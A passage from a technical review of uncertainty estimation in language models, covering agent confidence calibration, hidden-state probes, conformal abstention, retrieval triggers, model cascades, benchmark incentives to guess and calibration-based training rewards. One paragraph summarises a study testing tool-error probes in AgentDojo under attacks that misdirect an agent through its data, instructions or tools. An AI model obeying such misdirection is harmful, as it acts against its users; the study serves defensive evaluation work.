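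Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro used search to answer 300 HotpotQA questions, taking at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The baseline was a simple regression that used only the number of steps taken so far.

| Task and model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Brier, stated confidence | Brier, step number |
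|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen2.5-32B are too small to be reliable. Gemini's stated confidence ranked steps better than the step number, which did no better than chance on Gemini's short runs, but the stated confidence had a Brier score that was worse by 0.054. In ALFWorld, the step number did clearly better on both measures. Successful runs there end early and failing runs continue to the limit, so an agent still working at step 40 will probably fail.

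Pooling the steps may explain much of Llama's AUROC of 0.293, which means that its confidence tended to be higher at steps from failing runs than at steps from successful ones. Its stated confidence was about 30 points above the success rate in the first ten steps and 83 points above it in the last ten. Since at most a third of its runs succeeded, its confidence must have risen from roughly 60% to over 80% as the runs went on. The late steps, where confidence was highest, came mostly from failing runs. Llama's confidence might still rank runs correctly at the same step, and an operator who compares runs at a fixed checkpoint would need to test that separately.

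The baseline also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to finished runs. When they recalibrated Llama's stated confidence on finished runs too, its calibration error fell almost to zero. But the recalibrated score was close to 11% at every step, which was the average success rate across steps, so it was as useless for finding failures as score A in the ten-question example.

All four models became more overconfident toward the end of a run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The calibration error for all steps combined was 0.125, which hides the size of the late error and the shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. A single correction for all steps reduced the combined error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Operators should therefore check calibration at each stage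 of a run, especially in the late steps.

In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error tended to come early, about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later undid the damage, according to the planning program, yet no more than 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their remaining steps on repairs. But hard tasks probably also produce both more errors and more failures, so the first error may not have caused the failure.

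Other studies also found that agents are overconfident, but their results differ on when agents' confidence is most informative. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made in a review afterwards, although the difference was not always statistically significant. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), most OpenAI models became slightly better at predicting success as they worked through software tasks, while Claude models became worse and more overconfident.

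*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that confidence becomes informative only near the end of a run. Compared with its average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones. This is compatible with overconfidence late in a run, because confidence can differ between the two groups and still be too high in both. But a signal that appears at the last step is too late to save most of the compute used by a failing run.

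### Probes for failing runs and wrong tool calls

Hidden states may give an earlier warning of failure. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe predicted after one round which runs of TextCraft, a crafting game, would fail, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two small Qwen models. On WebShop, an online shopping task, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. For a Llama model on the same task, the probe was near chance at first.

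A probe can predict failure this early by recognizing a hard task, without detecting anything wrong with the current attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found this pattern in stated confidence. After training, an agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Recognizing a hard task is enough to hand it to a stronger model, but deciding whether to restart an attempt requires information about that attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a suitable design for testing probes. It keeps all attempts at a task in the same fold and compares each probe with a baseline that uses only run length.

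Single actions are easier to label than whole runs. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested probes on tool calls, in which a model names a function and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software can reject a call with a missing argument or the wrong type of value but cannot easily detect a plausible but wrong value, such as the wrong date for a flight. The researchers ran 18 models on 750 requests each and fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the last token of the call.

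Probes had AUROCs above 0.80 on most models that made few errors. The AUROC of token probabilities averaged 0.62 for models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. Probes trained on some types of error also detected other types, often with AUROCs above 0.75. However, the test sets were small, with at most 45 errors per model, because Yeats and colleagues analysed only models that got more than 80% of calls correct and tested on 30% of the requests. Each request also needed only one round of calls, so the tests did not include the context that accumulates over a long run.

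Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, used longer tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and messaging. They trained probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them on ordinary runs of other tasks and under three hostile conditions, in which someone tries to misdirect the agent through the data it reads, its instructions or its tools. The probes had to predict whether the agent's tool calls were right for the task, not whether it was under attack.

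| AUROC | Probe, ordinary | Token entropy, ordinary | Probe, hostile | Token entropy, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621–0.711 | 0.711–0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.575–0.642 | 0.782–0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.431–0.731 | 0.758–0.763 |

Token entropy had a higher AUROC than the probes in all twelve combinations of model and condition, including ordinary runs. In two of the hostile conditions, the probes did about as well as on ordinary runs. Every probe scored lowest under conflicting instructions, and the probe for Qwen2.5-14B fell below chance. This was the only case where a probe was significantly worse than the simpler scores after correction for multiple comparisons. Token entropy's AUROC for that model did not fall, so the attack affected the probe more than the outputs.

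The design put the probes at a disadvantage. They read the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written its call, while token entropy is computed from the finished call. They also read the model's last layer, although Yeats and colleagues got their best results from middle to late layers. The researchers had only 1,027 training steps from ordinary runs across all three models, and they usually fitted a separate probe for each step number. The results are a good reason to test a probe under hostile conditions before relying on it, but they do not show that a better-trained probe reading the finished call would fail.

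The comparison also leaves out 311 cases in which the agent should have called a tool but did not. Token entropy gives no score in these cases because there are no tool-call tokens to measure, but a probe on the prompt's last token still does. An operator who relies on token entropy for tool calls therefore needs a separate check for missed calls.

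## Tests of scores as rules for abstaining, searching and handing over

### From a score to a decision

Before using a score to make decisions, the operator has to specify how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Ghosh and colleagues gave their models a scoring rule of +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under this rule, an answer with probability p of being right earns 3p − 2 points on average, so the system should answer only when p is above two-thirds. If a wrong answer loses L points instead of 2, the threshold becomes L/(1 + L), which is 50% for L = 1 and 90% for L = 9. Passing can also lose points. If a person handles every passed question and each one counts as −0.5, the system should answer whenever 3p − 2 is above −0.5, and the threshold falls to 50%.

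The rule compares p with a fixed number, so it needs calibrated scores. In the ten-question example, score B gave 90% confidence to four answers, all correct, and 70% to two answers, one of them correct. With a threshold of two-thirds, the system answers these six questions and earns 5 − 2 = 3 points. It would have earned 4 by answering only the first four. After relabelling, the last two answers have 50% confidence, so the system abstains on them under the same rule.

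An operator with enough staff to handle six questions in ten needs only a score that ranks questions well. The system answers the four with the highest scores, and under score B these are the same four before and after relabelling. In both cases the software around the model should apply the cut-off, because models follow thresholds in their instructions only loosely.

### Setting a threshold from marked answers

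Many operators would rather limit errors than assign them a penalty, for example by requiring that at most 5% of the answers given are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the error rate among answered questions the selective risk. The simplest method is to mark a few hundred answers as right or wrong, sort them by score, and choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%.

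This method does not account for chance. If five of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 10% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound). *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that uses such upper bounds to choose the threshold. Using these bounds lowers coverage and requires more marking. To show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. Trying many thresholds on the same answers also makes it more likely that one will appear to meet the target by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Learn then Test, a framework that corrects for the number of thresholds tried.

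### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get a guarantee from marked examples. In its standard form it returns a set of candidate answers that contains a right one with at least a chosen probability. The operator gives each marked question a score for how badly the model did on the correct answer, such as 1 minus the model's confidence in it. Suppose nine marked questions have these scores, in order:

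0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.95

For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is the score at position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 0.70. The system then keeps every candidate with a score of at most 0.70, meaning a confidence of at least 30%. If the model gives London 55%, Cambridge 35% and Devon 10% as Babbage's birthplace, the set contains London and Cambridge.

The guarantee depends only on exchangeability, which means that the nine marked questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight and falling within the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is not calibrated or the score is poor, but a poor score makes the sets larger.

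The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate for a particular threshold typically lies between 68% and 92% with nine marked questions, and within about one point of 80% with 999.

The guarantee also covers all questions together, not just the ones a system chooses to answer. Suppose the system answers only when the set contains a single candidate, which happens for 60 of 100 questions, and the guarantee allows 20 misses across all 100. If all 20 misses fall among the 60 answered questions, a third of the system's answers are wrong.

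Conformal risk control extends the method to other losses, provided that the loss only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The number of wrong answers a system gives meets this condition. The error rate among its answers does not, because loosening the threshold can admit several right answers in a row and lower the rate. Earlier work on abstention therefore limited the joint error rate, which is the chance that a system both answers a question and gets it wrong. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a joint error rate of only 10%.

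Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, aim at the error rate among answered questions. Their operator chooses the coverage, and the method then calculates a lower bound on accuracy. Suppose the operator has 99 marked questions, 40 of them answered correctly, and wants to answer half of all questions. The threshold is the 50th lowest uncertainty score. If 30 of the 40 right answers fall within it, the bound is

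(30/41) ÷ 0.51 × (40/99) = 58%

The observed accuracy is 30 out of 50, or 60%, so the bound is only slightly more cautious. It is still too generous, because the derivation treats 40/99 as the model's exact accuracy when it is an estimate from 99 questions. An operator who needs a firm limit on errors should use an upper confidence bound instead.

### When new questions differ

No guarantee of this type holds under arbitrary changes in the questions. Suppose 90% of a system's accepted answers are about well-known people, and 3% of these are wrong. The other 10% are about obscure people, and 23% of these are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, which meets the system's target. If obscure people later make up half of the accepted answers, the error rate rises to 13%, although the model and the threshold have not changed. Even while the system met its target, 23% of the accepted answers about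 obscure people were wrong.

Operators can reweight the marked examples to match the new mix only if they know how the mix has changed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an alternative that adjusts the threshold after each question, depending on whether the system gave a wrong answer. This method needs prompt and accurate feedback, which a system that answers factual questions for the public rarely gets. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration*, from November 2026, still assumes that calibration and future questions come from the same source.

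### Hidden states in conformal methods

A better score cannot restore a guarantee that has lost its assumption, but it may do less badly when the questions change. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested this with a score based on hidden states. They convert each layer's states into token probabilities, once with the question in the prompt and once without it, and measure how much the question raises the probability of the answer:

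gain at a layer = average over tokens of [ln p(token, with question) − ln p(token, without question)]

They add up the gains over all layers, rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1 across each question's sampled answers, and average them for each distinct answer. The final score gives equal weight to this average and to the answer's share of the samples.

To test the method under shift, they calibrated it on one subject in MMLU-Pro and evaluated it on another, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The miss rate, which is the share of answer sets without a right answer, was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, an existing conformal method. The average set contained 1.80 answers, compared with 2.17 for SConU-Pro. The gains were much smaller on medical questions without a change of subject, where the miss rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 23.2% to 22.6%.

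This is modest evidence that hidden states help. Half of the score is ordinary agreement among samples, and the comparison with SConU-Pro doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden-state half. The method also needs 50 samples per question on MMLU-Pro, so it lacks a probe's speed. The researchers rescale the gains within each question, so the hidden-state half compares candidate answers with one another. This makes it poorly suited to recognizing questions on which every candidate is wrong, which a system needs to do in order to abstain.

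Sampling also limits how strict the guarantee can be. If 15% of the marked questions have no correct answer among their samples, no threshold can bring the miss rate below about 15%. Wang and colleagues keep these questions in the calibration set because removing them would make the guarantee look better than it is.

Xu and colleagues' method needs only one answer. It measures how strongly the model's feed-forward networks change and rotate the hidden states, and how closely the states align with those typical of right answers. A trained classifier combines these measurements with the token probabilities. With Gemma 3 4B, its AUROC on six datasets ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, and it beat the best of eight other scores on each by 0.01 to 0.16. Some of this advantage comes from labels, because the classifier was trained on marked answers and most of the other scores were not. At the chosen coverage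 levels, answers were right 75% of the time on average, far below the accuracy needed to meet a strict error limit.

### A test at stated error rates

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system held to a stated error rate actually achieves it. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They set the threshold for target rates from 5% to 30% on 150 marked questions, using the simple method with no allowance for luck, and then measured the error rate on 150 others. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual rates in percentage points. The last row averages the paper's results for each model.

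| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted sequence probability | 18.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 8.4 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | 8.3 | 18.9 | 55.1 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 6.1 | 21.5 | 49.1 |
| Semantic entropy and correctness probe | 5.3 | 15.6 | 49.4 |

Semantic entropy can fail at strict targets because of self-consistent errors. If the samples agree completely on 30% of the questions, those questions all score 0. If 12% of the answers to them are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate below 12%. For a Qwen model, the correctness probe gave different scores to answers with the same semantic entropy, and often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores.

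Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves results. Their detailed figures support this for sequence probability, where the gap shrank in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but not for semantic entropy, where it shrank in only five. The average on TriviaQA improved mainly because Gemma's gap fell from 21.5 points to 5.7. An operator who already draws ten samples should therefore test the probe on their own model before adding it.

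A large gap can appear even when the system gives no wrong answers. If no threshold met the target, the system declined every question, and the researchers counted the model's ordinary error rate as the result. This happened often on MedicalQA, where the models got only 17% to 23% of the questions right. Declining every question there is safe but useless. The small calibration sets also add noise. If a threshold accepts 50 of 150 answers, a 5% target allows only two errors, so one more or fewer can change whether the threshold meets the target.

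### Searching only when the model is unsure

Retrieval gives a model passages from a document collection or search engine before it answers. It supplies missing facts but can bring in irrelevant or conflicting text, so Lin and colleagues describe it as worthwhile only when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. An uncertainty score can trigger retrieval. FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token's probability is below a threshold. DRAGIN combines token uncertainty with attention, and SeaKR uses the model's internal states.

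In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared these systems with 27 general uncertainty scores on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 500 questions from each of six datasets and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. Questions in Natural Questions mostly need one fact, while those in HotpotQA need several. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of searches per question.

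| Trigger | Signal | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | – | 44.6%, 0 | 28.6%, 0 |
| Always search once | – | 49.6%, 1.00 | 41.0%, 1.00 |
| Highest token entropy | token probabilities | 50.6%, 0.73 | 41.4%, 0.99 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | sampling | 51.2%, 0.58 | 41.0%, 0.95 |
| FLARE | token probabilities | 45.0%, 2.07 | 37.2%, 4.07 |
| DRAGIN | token probabilities, attention | 48.0%, 2.24 | 43.0%, 2.56 |
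| SeaKR | hidden states | 40.6%, 1.00 | 42.4%, 1.76 |

On Natural Questions, simple scores avoided a quarter to two-fifths of the searches without losing accuracy. They did best on TriviaQA, where always searching lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. A trigger based on the highest token entropy reached 65.0% there with 0.22 searches per question. On HotpotQA, the same scores triggered a search for nearly every question.

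The reported compute for the sampling trigger is too low because it leaves out the samples. The figure for Natural Questions is 1.6 model calls per question, which counts only the first answer and a second answer after each search. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as token entropy. Where searches take little compute, ten samples can easily use more than the searches they avoid.

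SeaKR's results show that a signal can predict well without leading to good decisions about when to search. Its signal was the best of those compared at predicting whether the model could answer without help on SQuAD and TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78. Yet the system still searched once for every question on these datasets, so the signal saved no searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions combine several facts, the AUROC was 0.37, worse than chance. SeaKR also made 14.6 model calls per question on Natural Questions and was less accurate there than never searching, so its prompts or other parts of the system must have lowered its accuracy. Because the comparison tests whole systems, it cannot establish whether hidden states make a good trigger for searching. Among the 27 general scores, which shared one setup, those based on internal states generally ranked lower on both accuracy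 and AUROC.

All of these triggers predict whether the model will be wrong, but the operator needs to know whether a search will help. If the model has a 40% chance of being right alone and a 35% chance after reading poor passages, it should not search, however uncertain it is. On MuSiQue, another multi-fact dataset, accuracy was 10.6% without searching and 10.0% with a single search, so searching did not help overall even though the model was usually wrong without it.

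A model's stated confidence can also trigger a search if the model has been trained for it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports tests of such a model on 500 questions from each of five datasets. The model searched on 48.1% of questions and matched the reference answer exactly on 41.6%, a higher match rate than FLARE, DRAGIN or always searching achieved. Without the training, the same prompt worked poorly.

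### Passing hard questions to a larger model

In a cascade, a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the score is poor. *UCCI* (2026) states the aim as reaching a required accuracy at the lowest average cost. Suppose the small model costs $1 per 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, while the large one costs $10 and gets 900 right. The system sends the 300 questions with the worst scores to the large model, which gets 240 of them right.

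With a good score computed from the small model's finished answers, the small model would have correctly answered only 120 of the 300 questions it passes on, so it correctly answers 580 of the 700 it keeps. With a weaker score read before the answer, it might pass on 300 questions of which it would have correctly answered 150, so it would correctly answer only 550 of the 700 it keeps.

| Policy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Right answers |
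|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $1.00 | 700 |
| Large model only | $10.00 | 900 |
| Pass on 300 at random | $3.70 | 760 |
| Pass on 300, score after the answer | $1.00 + $3.00 = $4.00 | 820 |
| Pass on 300, score before the answer | $0.70 + $3.00 = $3.70 | 790 |

The early score saves 30 cents, because the small model does not answer the questions it passes on. The early score also loses 30 right answers. The saving grows with the small model's cost, reaching $1.50 at $5 per 1,000 questions.

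A cascade helps only if the questions it sends to the large model are harder for the small model and the large model does better on them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested these conditions on grading students' work. A cascade of Claude models sent 7% of cases to the large model and came close to its accuracy. The small GPT model handed over 47% of cases, many of them only moderately hard. A Gemini cascade cut costs by 81% but was less accurate than the large model because the small model's confidence was poorly calibrated.

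Some scores are of no use to a router. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that average token entropy was near zero for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. Calibration matters more when a router compares two models' confidence, because both scores must be on the same scale. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that calibrating the scores of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved routing on every dataset it tested.

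Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, routed questions before any model had answered. They trained a linear probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and the open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each question, the router chooses the option with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × relative cost

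where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On the MATH dataset, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it matched that option's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75, though with only 30 problems this means 28 right answers.

On grade-school mathematics, the router selected one 7-billion-parameter model, which got 94.5% right for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40. An operator could have found that saving without a probe by testing each model once. The savings on MATH are better evidence, but the researchers found them by varying λ, whereas an operator would have to choose λ beforehand, using separate questions. Every candidate model also has to process the question, and the operator needs access to each model's hidden states.

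### Does it help to know before the answer?

Roy and colleagues recommend probes because they can give a warning before the model answers, but this early warning is less accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, their probe's AUROC was 0.630 before the answer, compared with 0.752 for output confidence after it. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts losing 20% of the right answers, the early probe would stop about 35% of the wrong answers and output confidence about 55%.

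Other early probes do considerably better. The correctness probes of Phillips and colleagues also read the last token of the prompt, and their AUROCs on TriviaQA were 0.75 to 0.89. Phillips and colleagues trained on 700 questions per model and used a language model to grade the answers, whereas Roy and colleagues trained on at most 400 questions at a time and used a program that required an exact match. Either difference may have raised the AUROCs. Early probes can therefore be accurate enough to use, at least on familiar kinds of question.

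For short answers, though, the system can generate the answer, check it and withhold it if it is bad, so it does not need an early score. An early score matters when the system shows text as the model writes it, or when the answer follows thousands of tokens of reasoning. In the second case, the probe may be less accurate. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the information was still present, but the network did no better than the linear probe at medium effort.

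A model can also state its confidence before it answers. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a method called CoCA, which rewards a model for right answers and for first stating a confidence close to its current success rate on the question. They compared CoCA with a probe and with an assessor, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict success from the question's text alone. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below, with AUROC first and ECE second.

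| Score before the answer | Mathematics | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.84, 0.12 | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.21 |
| Assessor, question text only | 0.83, 0.24 | 0.55, 0.29 | 0.61, 0.26 |
| CoCA | 0.71, 0.10 | 0.72, 0.16 | 0.69, 0.26 |

The probe was best at ranking mathematics problems, but the assessor was almost as good without access to the model's hidden states. Most of the probe's early signal on these problems could therefore reflect how difficult the question is, which another model can judge from the text. This weakens the case for using hidden states to give an early warning, even where the warning is useful.

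On code, the probe's average calibration error was 71 points. The model solved about 77% of these problems, so overconfidence can account for at most 23 of those points, and the probe's confidence must mostly have been far too low. With a threshold of two-thirds, the system would have declined most of the problems it could solve. CoCA's confidence was much more reliable on code, although it too had been trained only on mathematics. For the two smaller models, CoCA had a higher AUROC than the probe in all three subjects.

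Unlike a probe, CoCA requires the operator to retrain the model. The 7-billion-parameter version was about 2 points less accurate in mathematics and 2.5 points less accurate on factual questions than the model used with the probe. CoCA also takes about ten tokens to write its confidence, while a probe needs none. A majority vote among sampled answers used about 9,500 tokens per mathematics problem to produce a score, but it had a higher AUROC there, 0.80 against 0.73 for CoCA in the same comparison. On code, CoCA had the higher AUROC, 0.74 against 0.69.

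Neither Roy and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the simplest early score, the probabilities of the answer's first token. An operator with access to these probabilities should try them before building a probe for early warnings.

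## Experiments that train models with uncertainty signals

Most of the methods described so far leave the model unchanged and attach a score to its answers. Developers can also use an uncertainty signal during training, so that the model states more accurate confidence or makes fewer errors. For example, CoCA rewards a model for predicting its own success rate. Such training has to overcome the incentive to guess that most benchmarks create.

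### Tests that reward guessing

A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why confident guessing persists through the later stages of training. They reviewed ten tests from prominent leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for declining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some false statements gets 5 or 6.

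*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, o4-mini's accuracy stayed at about 20% and GPT-5-mini's rose slightly above it. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points to GPT-5-mini's right answers and 55.9 to its wrong ones, so only about 9% of its guesses were right. Declining those questions was therefore reasonable, but it lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy score.

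Pretraining leaves many gaps for a model to fill with guesses. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once. By an argument that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts seen exactly once estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. A calibrated base model spreads its probability over many plausible dates in such cases, and nearly all of them are wrong. For N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

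error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, a 20% share of facts seen once implies an error rate of at least 18%. The proof covers arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, and it assumes that the training data contain no errors. Later training can teach the model to decline instead, but a developer who selects models by accuracy will tend to reject the result.

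As a remedy, the researchers propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each question, including any penalty for errors. To test it, they applied a safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. With an open rubric, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty tested, including zero.

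The result at zero is less striking than it looks, because the researchers changed the safeguard there so that the model picked the better answer when its answers disagreed, instead of declining. The experiment also suggests that the penalty matters more than announcing it. With a one-point penalty that the prompt did not mention, the safeguard raised scores by 7 to 23 points. Announcing the penalty raised scores without the safeguard by 3 to 20 points. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. This fits the earlier finding that models follow stated thresholds only loosely.

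These results show which behaviour each scoring rule favours. They do not measure how much benchmarks have contributed to guessing in deployed models.

### Have the benchmarks changed?

Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers relative to declining, to a limited extent. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that does this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, describes the test's net score in *All evaluations* as running from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining and 0 for equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The company also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely cited overall ranking. In version 4 of the index, accuracy and the hallucination rate on this test each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat. In version 5.0.1, current in late November 2026, accuracy has a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations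 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

With those weights, guessing lowers a model's score on this test. The hallucination rate appears to be the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% right and had a hallucination rate of 88%. By this definition, it got about 40% of all questions wrong (88% of the other 46%), which fits its reported net score of 13. Suppose a model gets 50% right, gets 25% wrong and declines 25%. If it instead guesses on the declined questions and gets a fifth of them right, its accuracy rises to 55%, which adds 0.5 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 100%, which subtracts 2.5 points.

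The rest of the index has changed much less. HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of the index, scores only whether the first answer is right, and several of the coding and science tests score only whether the work passes. Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties added to established tests because specialized hallucination tests attract little attention. The index has mostly added a specialized test instead, though counting that test in the overall ranking partly addresses their concern. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination.

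### A reward for honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it creates the same incentive to guess as a benchmark does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score:

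reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 1 − 0.1² | 0.99 |
| Right | 10% | 1 − 0.9² | 0.19 |
| Wrong | 10% | 0 − 0.1² | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0 − 0.9² | −0.81 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

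The second term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. When the model states its true chance, its expected reward is p², which increases with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

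Rewarding calibration alone would not have this second property. An honest answer at 60% confidence would then earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. The squared gap is also safer than a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. Under that penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, again less than the deliberately wrong answer.

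The reward does not teach a model to decline, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero if the model reports that chance. The operator still needs a threshold to withhold such answers.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often lack information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares their method, RLCR, with several scores for a model trained with the ordinary reward for correctness.

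| Score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer's token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
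| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

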